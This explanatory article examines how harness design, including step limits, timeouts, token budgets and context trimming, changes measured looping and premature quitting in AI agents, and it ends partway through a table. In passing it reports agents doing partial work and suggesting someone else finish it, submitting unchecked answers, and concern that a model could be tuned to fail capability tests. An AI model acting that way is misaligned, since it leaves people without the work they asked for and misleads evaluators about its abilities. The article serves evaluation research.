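# How harness design changes measured stalling and quitting in AI agents

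## What stalling and quitting are and how they are counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, writing a command, reading the result and then writing the next command. A language model by itself can only produce text, so every agent also needs an ordinary program, called the harness, that gives the model its task, runs the commands, returns the results, trims the record when it grows too long and decides when the run ends. Many engineers say "scaffold" instead, though usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) starts from a question one of its writers had posted about what people mean by the two words, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms.

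Evaluators test agents on tasks with a checkable result, such as repairing a program until its tests pass, and report the share of tasks solved. Some runs fail because the agent keeps repeating the same failing command, submits half-finished work with most of its budget unused, or reaches a limit while doing something useful. A stall is a stretch of a run in which the agent acts but makes no progress. A premature quit occurs when a run ends with the task unsolved and usable budget remaining. Both can result from the model, the harness or the way the two interact, and the published numbers for them depend heavily on the counting rule.

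### One short run

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to fix a bug in a small program that handles dates. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the tools (open a file, list a directory, edit a file, run the tests, submit) and the task. The model replies with a call to open `date.py`. The harness runs the call and gets an error because no file of that name exists. It appends the call and the error to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The model then lists the directory and finds `dates.py`. In three more calls, the agent opens the file, edits it and submits. The harness ends the run, and a grader runs the tests. Each round of acting and reading the result is a step, and the full record of the steps is the trajectory, or transcript.

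Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop the form that most agents still use. Their agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia with three actions: search for a page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. At each step the model chose its next action from the context, meaning everything it had seen and done so far. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the harness's share of the work into one equation:

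$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the text in front of the model at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it writes, $o_t$ is what the tool returns, and $\oplus$ means appending. The engineer who wrote the harness chose what to append. Shortening the error, leaving out the failed call, or retrying the call without showing the model anything would have given the model a different text from which to choose its next action.

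Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, define a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model do such tasks. Five parts of it can change whether and how a run stalls:

- Limits on steps, on time, or on tokens (the units in which models read and write text). The harness ends the run when it hits one, with or without having told the model how much was left.
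- History management. A model can see only so much text at one step, so on a long run the harness has to delete or summarize older material. An agent that can no longer see a failed attempt may well make it again.
- Error messages, which can reach the model in full, in shortened form, or not at all.
- Retries and loop detectors, which resend a failed call or step in once the agent has repeated itself too often.
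- Standing instructions about when to stop. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 then withheld answers even after finding the information it needed.

### Four ways to end without a solution

A score of zero doesn't show why a run failed, so an evaluator who wants to know has to sort the failed runs by cause.

Yao and colleagues found that a frequent error in their agents was repeating earlier thoughts and actions. They read 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories and grouped these loops with other faulty reasoning. That category made up 47% of the failures, compared with 16% when the model reasoned without tools. They did not report loops separately. In a footnote, they suspected that the loops came from greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the model's most probable next token. The earliest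 explanation for agent loops therefore involved a setting that the experimenter chooses, and not only the model's ability.

An agent can quit prematurely by submitting, declining or handing the work back. ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, gives examples in its guidelines for testing models, such as an agent that has plenty of token budget left but submits an answer without checking it or attempts only an easier version of the task. The guidelines also list "laziness", which includes doing part of the work and suggesting that someone else finish it. The log does not always show which kind of quit took place. In *TIDE* (2026), which tested 17 models on puzzles, household tasks and online shopping, the prompt gave the step limit and told the model to output "stop" when it had reached the target or could not go on. A model therefore gave the same output whether it wrongly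 believed it had succeeded or had given up. An evaluator has to read the reasoning just before the stop to tell which happened.

An agent may also ask for approval or a missing detail and wait for a reply when there is no user. ARC Evals lists this among the wrong assumptions that models make about their situation, and attributes such habits partly to the difference between what suits a commercial assistant, which usually has a user to answer it, and what suits an unattended test. The harness largely determines how such a run appears in the log. If the harness treats any message without a tool call as a final answer, the run ends and resembles a quit. If it sends an automatic "please continue", the agent may ask again, and the log may resemble a loop. If it waits for a reply, the run times out. To count these runs, an evaluator has to search the logs for the question itself, because the final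 event could be any of the three.

In a cut-off run, the harness stops an agent that is still working, so nobody can know whether it would have solved the task, kept repeating itself, or quit. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They call these records censored and don't count them as deaths. It is likewise a mistake to count a cut-off run as quitting.

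An example shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose an agent solves 40 tasks out of 100, quits on 15 and reaches the step limit on 45. With unlimited steps, it would eventually quit on somewhere between 15% and 60% of runs, and there is no way to narrow that range from these data. Raising the limit can also increase the number of observed quits without any change in the model, because runs that would have ended at the old limit now have time to quit.

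There is some indirect evidence about the steps a cap cuts off. Yao and colleagues capped their agents at 7 steps on one question set and 5 on another, and defended the caps by noting that runs of exactly that length made up only 0.84% and 1.33% of all runs with correct answers. Since so few correct runs used every allowed step, a slightly higher cap probably would not have led to many more correct answers. However, these figures don't show whether the capped agents would have quit or looped.

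A crashed run needs its own label. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when an agent hits a provider's rate limit and fails silently, the evaluation software records a wrong answer, even though the model may never have had a chance to reply. ARC Evals counts a wrongly set token or time limit as the same kind of infrastructure bug.

### The measures

Four measures cover most needs, provided that whoever reports them also states the details.

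The exact repeat rate is the share of steps whose call matches an earlier call character for character. A stricter variant covers only steps that follow an error. Gumaan measured how often a model using greedy decoding repeats the failed call token for token once the failure is on record. For six small models, the rate was 19%, compared with 0% before the failure.

The normalized repeat rate is computed after rewriting every call into a standard form, so that calls differing only in how they spell a file path count as the same. How much to standardize is a matter of judgment. Reading lines 1 to 50 of a file and then lines 1 to 60 is close to a repeat, but an agent reading a long file in sections is making progress, and a rule that ignores line numbers would count those reads as a loop.

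Measuring the share of runs that end in a loop requires specifying how many final calls to check, such as the last three. Measuring the share that quit early requires a threshold and a unit, such as more than half of the step limit left unused.

*TIDE* offers a more formal measure, the Loop Ratio. It treats a run as a path through states of the environment. A cycle is a piece of the path that leaves a state and comes back to it, with no smaller cycle inside, and a single call that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the cycle just before it. If $\mathcal{L}_{loop}$ is the set of all loops in the runs, and a loop runs from step $i$ to step $j$, then

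$$LR = \frac{\sum_{l_{ij} \in \mathcal{L}_{loop}} (j - i)}{\text{total actions}}$$

The first pass through a cycle doesn't count, which seems fair, since an agent learns that something fails by trying it once. But the definition misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls, neither of which changes the state. Each call is then a cycle of its own, and no cycle matches the one before it, so the ratio stays at zero however long this goes on.

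### One transcript, several answers

In the following invented run, the agent has to make a failing test pass within 30 steps and 200,000 tokens.

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | list the files | file names |
| 2 | start the test job | job 7 started |
| 3 | check job 7 | still running |
| 4 | check job 7 | still running |
| 5 | check job 7 | finished; one date test fails |
| 6 | open `src/dates.py` | contents, 32 lines |
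| 7 | replace line 40 of `src/dates.py` | error: no line 40 |
| 8 | replace line 40 of `src/dates.py` | same error |
| 9 | replace line 40 of `./src/dates.py` | same error |
| 10 | replace line 40 of `src//dates.py` | same error |
| 11 | replace line 40 of `src//dates.py` | same error |
| 12 | submit | run ends, test still fails |

All three spellings of the path refer to the same file. By step 12 the agent has used 130,000 tokens. For the Loop Ratio, the state here is the files on disk plus the status of the job.

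| Measure | Steps counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat rate | 4, 5, 8, 11 | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Normalized repeat rate | 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Normalized repeats that return nothing new | 4, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| The same, with job checks exempt | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Loop Ratio, exact text | 4, 8, 11 | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Exact repeat directly after an error | 8, 11 | 2 of 5 errors (40%) |
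| Ends in a loop (last three calls before submitting) | 9 to 11 | no on exact text, yes after normalizing |
| Quits with over half the budget left | 12 | yes by steps (60% left), no by tokens (35% left) |

The repeat figures for this single transcript range from 25% to 50%. Two of the rules give 33% by coincidence. The only steps they both count are 8 and 11, and one of them counts two sensible job checks while missing two pointless edits.

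Checking on a job that is still running is correct, and it proves useful in step 5. Yet step 4 on its own looks the same as step 8, because both repeat an earlier call and get the same reply. They differ in a way the text doesn't show, since the next check on a running job may return something new, whereas line 40 will never appear in a file of 32 lines. An evaluator can exempt a list of status calls in advance, but will then miss an agent that polls a dead job forever. Or the evaluator can wait to see whether the repeats ever produce a new result, but a run may be cut off before that is clear.

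The limits affect the count as much as the counting rule does. With a limit of 11 steps, the same behavior would have been recorded as a cut-off run, not a quit. With a limit of 15, the submission at step 12 would have left 20% of the steps unused, and the run would not have counted as an early quit by either unit.

### Checking the labels that language models assign

Text-matching rules can't detect whether an agent is making progress, so evaluators often give trajectories to a second language model, the judge, with a written definition of the behavior to look for. Anthropic's guide says that such graders need to be calibrated against human judgments, and the few published checks of labels similar to stalling support this.

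For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 web-browsing runs and judge, among other things, whether the agent had looped through actions that made no progress toward the goal. They then put the same question to GPT-4o mini, a small model of that period, and measured its precision (the share of flagged runs that did contain a loop) and recall (the share of runs with a loop that it flagged). Precision ranged from 78% to 92%. Recall ranged from 17% to 59%, depending on what the model was shown of the web page, and was highest when it was shown neither a screenshot nor the page's underlying structure.

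The measured rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. If 40% of runs contain a loop, the judge with the lowest recall would report about 7%, and the one with the highest about 30%, though both are the same model reading the same runs. Current judges are much stronger, but the same formula applies to them, and a judge with high precision can still report too low a rate if its recall is low. Kapoor and colleagues checked 31 to 49 flagged runs by hand for each of three labels and found precision of 0.87 to 1.00. They did not measure recall, because missed cases are hard to find in long transcripts, so it is unclear how far their rates fall short. A check that can support a rate has to include a sample of runs that the judge did not flag.

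Changing the judge can also change the measured rate. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports labels for 40 rounds of negotiation between agents. People marked "coordination withdrawal", which is related to quitting, in 42.5% of the rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked it in 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 47.5%. The two models had different instructions, so the gap between them reflects both the models and their instructions and does not show which model judges better.

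Reports of this kind usually include Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Rare labels make kappa hard to read. Imagine two people who each flag 4 runs out of 100 and have only one of those runs in common. They agree on 94 runs, but chance alone would give about 92, and kappa comes to 0.22. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has a real example: for needless tool calls, raw agreement was 0.95 and kappa 0.23 (in a version of the statistic for several raters). Kappa alone would make those raters look careless, and raw agreement alone would hide how little they agree on the few positive cases. Since stalls can be rare in strong agents, a report should give both figures and the number of positives.

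People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely a judge can match them. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labeled transcripts without knowing which model had produced them, how the run had scored or how the judge had labeled them. The judge's kappa against their majority vote ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 over four kinds of error. On one kind it reached 0.71 while the experts agreed with one another at only 0.40, which is possible because a majority vote can cancel out individual errors. Lù and colleagues had a second person relabel some of their runs and found 89% agreement on whether the agent had succeeded, but how well people agree on their loop label is unknown.

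Long logs are also harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 coding runs. The judges did well on narrow questions, such as which files the agent had read or whether it had exhausted a resource. They did badly on questions that required following every action through a long log. Spotting three identical commands in a row is a narrow task that a script can do. Deciding whether forty varied steps amounted to progress is closer to the questions the judges did badly on.

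### What a stall rate describes

According to Anthropic's guide, a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model working together. On that view, even a perfectly counted stall rate, such as looping in 30% of steps, describes the pair, though readers will naturally take it as a fact about the model alone. Gumaan goes further for one class of failure and attributes it to the harness.

In *TIDE*, Loop Ratios varied widely between models and, for the same model, between benchmarks. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, all 17 models got the same prompt, and their Loop Ratios ranged from 0.0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 63.3% for Mistral-7B, so looping clearly depends partly on the model. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.3% on household tasks and 36.7% on online shopping. In recordings of agents operating desktop computers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looped in 1.4% of its actions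 on one benchmark and 21.6% on another. A single figure for how much a model loops would be misleading for either model. These comparisons within a model vary the task, and in the desktop recordings perhaps the harness too, so they don't show how much the harness contributes. Measuring that requires experiments that change one harness setting while keeping the model and tasks fixed.

Stalling matters to people who evaluate capability because it can hide an ability. ARC Evals wants test scores to reflect what a model could do after moderate further work, since users will try many prompts and a thief or a company employee could retrain the model. An outside evaluator may also worry that a developer has tuned a model to fail the test. Its guidelines therefore class quitting with ample budget left as a spurious failure, meaning one that is easy to fix and doesn't reflect a limit of capability.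 ARC Evals says its sorting of failures is informed guesswork that it has not confirmed by experiment.

Evaluators of goal pursuit want to know how hard a model keeps working toward an aim when the work goes badly. They use stalls as evidence, but a stall can make a model seem more or less persistent than it is. An agent that repeats a failing call forty times looks tenacious, but Gumaan's results suggest that leaving the failed call in the context can be enough to produce repetition in small models. Stopping after ten steps can look like a lack of effort, when the instructions may have told the agent to stop once it could not proceed. Before attributing either behavior to a disposition, meaning a tendency the model shows under stated conditions, an evaluator has to know what the harness showed the model at the step where it repeated itself or gave up.

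## Setting step limits, timeouts and token budgets

Enforcing a step limit and telling the model about it are separate settings, and they affect how a run ends in different ways. A harness can end every run at 50 steps without showing the model that number, or it can write "you have 50 steps" into the prompt without counting them.

If a harness enforces a limit that the prompt doesn't mention, the limit affects only the runs that reach it. Until then, the agent sees the same text as it would with no limit, so it behaves the same way. When it reaches the limit, the log shows a cut-off run. A limit stated in the prompt can change every run, including runs that end long before reaching it, because the model reads the number before choosing each action. The agent may hurry, save its last step for submitting, or keep working because it sees that plenty of its budget remains.

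Some harnesses tell the model the time limit in advance and also report when a command reaches it. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), the harness kills any single command after 1,800 seconds. The tool description states this limit, and when the harness kills a command, the model gets exit status 124, which marks a timeout.

The effect of a step limit also depends on how the harness counts steps. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) set the step cap using each harness's own option, which was `--max-turns` in Claude Code, `step_limit` in mini-SWE-agent and `build.steps` in OpenCode. These options may not count steps the same way, since a reply with three tool calls could be one step or three. When the run command included a time limit, it was 2,760 seconds for the DeepSeek and Claude Opus models and 5,760 seconds for GLM-5.3-Flash, so comparing GLM-5.3-Flash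 with the other models would also mean comparing runs with different time limits.

A harness can inherit a limit that nobody chose. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), some agents declared their session complete with hours left. They then went silent because the software kit under the harness had stopped its loop after a small default number of end-of-turn signals. The log of such a run looks like a premature quit, and the agent did announce that it had finished, but the default setting ended the run.

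### Budgets the agent can't see

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, asked whether agents do more work when they have a larger budget. Their agents answered hard research questions with two tools, one that searched the web and one that opened a page. Each tool had its own cap, and a run ended when the agent gave an answer or used up either cap. The standard agent saw no count of its remaining calls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are difficult to find online, the averages per question were:

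| Cap per tool | Count shown | Searches | Pages opened | Cost (cents) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 | 10.3% |
| 30 | no | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 | 10.5% |
| 100 | no | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 | 12.6% |
| 10 | yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 | 12.8% |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. Liu and colleagues report that the agent stopped with room left in its context window because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

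The two-point gain in accuracy between those caps seems large for so little extra searching. It may be partly chance, since repeated runs at the higher cap varied by about 1.2 points. But the lower cap may also have cut a few runs short, which would barely change the average number of searches. If 5% of runs would each have gone on for another ten searches, the averages would differ by only half a search, and those runs could account for the whole gain.

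The search cap would determine how many runs count as premature quits under a rule that counts every unsolved run with at least half its budget left. Only 0.8% of the BrowseComp questions needed more than 50 searches, so with a cap of 100, nearly every run ended with at least half its searches unused. The agent got about 87% of the questions wrong, so the rule would label about 87% of runs as premature quits. With a cap of 10, the average run used 79% of its searches, and the rule would label far fewer.

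Liu and colleagues then added a budget tracker. At the start of a run, it gives the agent a short guide to using its tools, both when the budget is ample and when it is nearly gone. After every tool result, it adds the number of calls used and left for each tool, and a line urging the agent to make the best use of them. With caps of 100 calls, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Several of those gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, though it would be surprising if all nine were increases by chance.

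With a cap of 10, the agent with the tracker did about as well as the standard agent with a cap of 100, at 31% lower cost. The saving comes from the lower cap, because when both agents were capped at 10, the one with the tracker searched more, opened nearly twice as many pages and cost more than the standard agent. Liu and colleagues added the tracker's numbers and the accompanying advice together, so it is unclear which made the agent use more of its budget.

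### Stopping on evidence or at the deadline

An agent can use more of its budget without using it well. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, 2026) gave agents a search tool that had stopped working and recorded whether the agents noticed and whether they stopped using it.

The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining two facts from Wikipedia. Each question had its own ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. The agent had the same three actions as in *ReAct* (search, look up, finish), and the harness limited it to eight actions in total. To make the tool fail, Zhang and colleagues replaced its result with a paragraph from another question. They ran six versions of each question: the tool always worked, never worked, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result on. An agent could not do well in every version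 by always leaving at the first bad result or by never leaving.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether the result had been useful, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the run. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. All but one also recognized a supporting paragraph as useful 77–98% of the time when they first found it, so those models weren't simply calling everything useless.

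The three models mostly kept searching after judging five results in a row useless. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 such questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget on 282 of 284. When the harness made Haiku answer after the fifth useless result, it answered 114 of them correctly from memory.

That behavior might have been reasonable, because the basic prompt mentioned neither the limit nor that a missing answer counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several changes:

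- Permission: the prompt says the agent may also answer from its own knowledge.
- Stated budget: permission, plus the eight-action limit, a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong, and a counter after every result.
- Price: the stated budget, plus a charge of 0.05 points per call against 1 point for a correct answer.
- Stated rule: permission, plus an instruction to stop searching after five useless results in a row.
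- Running count: the agent sees how many results in a row it has judged useless and has to weigh continuing against answering.
- Enforced rule: after five useless judgments in a row, the harness removes the search tools and leaves only the finish action.

The success rate can't show what an agent's stopping responds to. Nor can a simple count of how often it stops after many failures, because failures take time to pile up, and an agent that always answers at its eighth action will seem to be responding to them. The remedy was a time-matched contrast, which compares histories of the same length that both end in a useless result. For an agent that has seen $t$ results,

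$$\Delta_t = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all } t \text{ useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

Suppose that after five results an agent answers in 30 of 100 runs where all five were useless, and in 10 of 100 runs where the second had helped. Then $\Delta_5$ is 0.20, and the agent is responding to how long it has gone without a useful result. An agent that responds only to elapsed time or the deadline answers equally often in both cases and scores zero. The overall $\Delta$ pools the decisions after three to six results and excludes the last action, which is the agent's last chance to answer.

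A negative $\Delta$ is harder to interpret because it means the agent answers more often when it has seen something useful, which can be sensible. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a second statistical model that separates the effect of having seen something useful from the effect of accumulating useless judgments. Each further useless judgment lowered the smaller models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points when they were unaided, but raised it by 15 to 17 points under the enforced rule.

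This table gives success averaged over the six versions, in percent, with $\Delta$ in brackets:

| Model | Basic prompt | Stated budget | Stated rule | Enforced rule | Stated budget and enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 (−0.11) | 32.8 (−0.18) | 20.6 (−0.31) | 23.7 (+0.33) | 37.5 (+0.21) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 (−0.02) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 26.7 (+0.09) | 32.8 (+0.37) | 33.7 (+0.27) |
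| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 (−0.06) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 47.4 (+0.33) | 47.8 (+0.20) |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 (−0.07) | 58.1 (0.00) | 52.6 (+0.08) | 57.2 (+0.33) | 57.8 (+0.19) |

Stating the budget in the prompt raised success for all four models, and it helped Qwen2.5-7B far more than the enforced rule did. But with the broken tool, the three smaller models gave 51–79% of their answers at the last allowed action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions and updated the prompt to match, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth for all three models. They made about twice as many tool calls but got no more questions right.

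The other prompts didn't fix this. Qwen3-8B, given permission alone, answered 55% of the questions where the tool recovered after three failures before it had any real result. Showing the smaller models their own running count left $\Delta$ between −0.14 and −0.24, so losing count wasn't the only problem. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before acting made it answer from memory on 97% of the questions with a broken tool, but it did this regardless of the evidence, including on many questions where the tool was about to recover.

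The enforced rule raised success for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the four models in the table by 2.6 to 9.7 points. Its $\Delta$ is positive by construction because the harness does the stopping. A better test is whether the stopping point stays the same when the budget changes, and with 16 actions Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B still answered at the sixth. In a control, the harness acted on random "useless" signals, issued as often as the model's own. For Qwen2.5-7B, the enforced rule gained 4.5 points over no rule but only 1.1 over the random one, so most of the benefit came from having to answer at some point. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 2.6 and 2.1 points, so most of the benefit came from the timing.

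Two features of the experiment limit where evaluators can use the rule. The threshold of five suits a tool that recovers within three failures. When Zhang and colleagues made the tool recover only after five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by about 14. The forced answers also came from memory, which works for questions about Wikipedia but would rarely give a coding agent a working patch. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest agent tested, responded partly to the evidence but still used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it.

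The two experiments suggest that stating a budget moves an agent's effort toward the limit. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 100 when agents with no stated budget made about 14 searches, so more effort meant more useful work. Zhang and colleagues set a limit that agents were already reaching, and raising it only added wasted searches. To find out which case applies, an evaluator can run the same tasks with two stated budgets and check whether the agent's stopping point changes with the budget.

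### When quitting sooner is better

Many runs that continue were never going to succeed, although evaluators tend to treat quitting as the problem and persistence as the solution. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run, and at every turn asked the same model either to estimate how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. In failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

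Here the models' forecasts for the whole run were too optimistic, whereas in the search experiment they judged each result correctly but didn't act on it. Task success and forecast quality were only weakly correlated (about 0.35).

Late warnings can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the harness had ended each run the first time the model called the task impossible, it would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most, but it wrongly called the task impossible at 6.6% of the turns it judged in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 saved the least and made this mistake at 2.2% of such turns. These figures come from replaying old runs, so they don't show how an agent would behave if it had to make these forecasts while working.

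The right setting depends on the purpose of the run. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, using 100,000 tokens on each success and 300,000 on each failure. It uses 18 million tokens in total, or 300,000 per solved task. If stopping earlier halves the tokens used on each failure but loses three successes, the total falls to about 12 million, or 210,000 per solved task. A company paying for the runs would probably accept that, but someone measuring what the model can do should not, because the score would leave out three tasks the model can solve.

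### Testing whether a budget binds

A budget binds if the agent would score higher with more of it. If the harness enforces a limit that the prompt never mentions, the log gives an upper bound on the score that a higher limit could produce. If 100 runs end in 50 solutions, 35 quits and 15 cutoffs, a higher limit can raise the score to 65 at most, apart from chance, because the 35 quits would have happened anyway. If the harness cut off no runs, a higher limit can't help. This reasoning fails when the prompt states the limit, because the number may have influenced the quits too.

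METR used a plot and a rerun to check its token budgets during a comparison of harnesses. The plot shows the score at each amount of tokens, counting every run that had not finished by then as a failure. If $s_i$ is 1 when run $i$ solves its task and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it ended, the score at $b$ tokens over $N$ runs is

$$S(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[u_i \le b]$$

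where $\mathbf{1}[u_i \le b]$ is 1 if the run ended within $b$ tokens and 0 if it didn't. A curve that levels off well before the limit suggests that the budget was large enough. A curve still climbing at the limit is a warning. METR also looked for a sudden rise at the very end, which could mean that agents short of tokens had panicked and submitted whatever they had.

With a budget of 8 million tokens, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. METR concluded that the token budget probably wasn't a large factor. This was a preliminary measurement of one model in one harness, and 8 million tokens might limit a later model that can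 make good use of longer runs.

The rerun was necessary because METR's harness showed the agent how many tokens it had left. When an agent is told its budget, the left part of the curve doesn't show how it would have done with a smaller one. In the search experiment, most of the smaller models given 16 actions had not answered by the eighth, so a curve would show a low score at that point. The same models given only 8 actions answered at the eighth and did just as well as with 16. An evaluator who uses the curve to predict scores under smaller budgets will overestimate how much budget the agent needs.

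A score that stays flat as the token budget grows can also mislead. An agent may submit early even when it is shown that plenty of budget remains, or it may wrap up because its context window is filling, which a larger total budget would not fix. If a rerun with more tokens leaves the score unchanged, the extra tokens didn't help under that harness, but the model may still be capable of a higher score.

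### Timeouts on single commands

Time limits on individual commands also cause stalls. For example, an agent may have to run a 35-second build when the harness allows only 20 seconds per command.

| Harness rule | What happens to the build | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the command at 20 seconds | never finishes, however often the agent tries | identical failed calls, perhaps a loop |
| Return at 20 seconds but let the build run on | finishes while the agent waits or checks again | one build call and one check |
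| Keep waiting inside the harness, up to 180 seconds | finishes during the first call | one call |
| Let the model choose the timeout | finishes if the model allows enough time | one call, or two if it guesses low |

Under the strictest rule, a retry starts from the beginning unless the build tool saves the parts it has finished. An agent can avoid this by running the build in the background, but only if it works out that the problem is the limit rather than the code. Every exact-repeat measure would count the retries against the model.

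*The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports a small experiment at the company Workloft. It tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in two harnesses, one with a fixed 20-second timeout and one where the model chose the timeout, up to 300 seconds. On a 35-second build, agents passed 1 of 4 runs with the fixed timeout and 4 of 4 when they set their own. They spent 8 to 10 turns struggling with the fixed timeout, compared with 3 when they could choose. On the seven ordinary tasks, agents passed every run in both harnesses. Four runs per harness is a very small sample, and the harnesses also differed in their instructions, tools and handling of old output. Still, the fixed timeout could plausibly cause these failures, because a 35-second build can't finish within 20 seconds.

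Harness builders have several ways around the problem. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a shell tool that reads its timeout from a settings file. In a variant for tasks whose commands take anywhere from an instant to several minutes, the model sets the timeout. The prompt in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) explains a soft timeout, which returns control to the agent while the command keeps running. The agent can then fetch more output, send the command input, or interrupt it and start again with a longer limit. *BOXBOX* (2026) extended the harness's own wait to 180 seconds because the model had to reread the whole context to ask for more time whenever control returned before a command had finished. The longer wait also removes many of the repeated status checks that a loop counter might flag.

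Some commands never return, and a longer timeout only makes those runs slower. In three public collections of agent runs, *RECEIPT* (2026) found 1,345 calls that were waiting for input, often at a prompt from a package manager or the version-control tool git. In production use, a third of the shell timeouts came from loops that the agent had written to wait for a build or a similar job. *RECEIPT* proposes showing the agent what a person would see on the screen, such as a prompt waiting for a reply.

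Timeout messages can also be wrong. In one run described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the harness reported that a command had "timed out after 3s", but the command kept running until it finished, holding up the turn for 45 seconds. An agent that trusts such a message may repeat something it has already done. Time limits on grading need checking too. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, a 300-second limit on the final scoring script was too short for tasks with long builds, and those runs ended with no score even if the agent had solved the task.

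*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of a harness without fixed timeouts. The harness gives the model a command line and leaves most other decisions to it. The model sets its own timeouts, edits its own history and can check how much it has spent. The tests used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026). Freehand outscored the model developers' own harnesses in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. With weaker models, the developers' harnesses did better.

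Those comparisons changed the instructions, tools, memory and timeouts together, so we can't tell from them how much the timeouts contributed. Freehand also beat a simpler harness that offered only a command line but kept a fixed workflow and fixed timeouts. A large set of tools therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the two harnesses still differed in at least their workflow and timeouts, and the comparison doesn't separate those effects. A test of the timeouts alone would run one harness twice on the same tasks, once with a fixed limit and once with a limit the model chooses, and count how many commands reached the limit in each run.

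## Choosing how old context is cut or summarized

An agent can have most of its token budget left and still fill its context window, the text it can see at one step. What the harness deletes or summarizes to make room affects whether the agent repeats work, forgets why it was doing something, or stops early.

Harnesses usually start cutting or summarizing old context well before the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction, in which a summary replaces older history, as a routine part of long runs. It attributes the early start to "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. Compacting early also reduces the amount of history the model has to process again at every step. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two problems with timing. A harness that waits until the window is nearly full leaves stale and mistaken material in the context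 for many steps. A harness that compacts at fixed intervals may do so halfway through a subtask and delete details the agent still needs.

### What the model sees at step 40

Suppose an agent has to make a failing date test pass without changing any public function. At step 5 it tries to install a newer date library, but the install fails because the machine has no network connection. At step 12 it decides to edit the parser and leave the formatter alone, because three other modules use the formatter. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which 840 are tool output. That share is realistic for coding, since *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports about 84% for SWE-agent, a harness for software repair.

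Before choosing its 40th action, the model reads the prompt and the following:

| Method | History in front of the model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | steps 1–39 in full | 39,000 |
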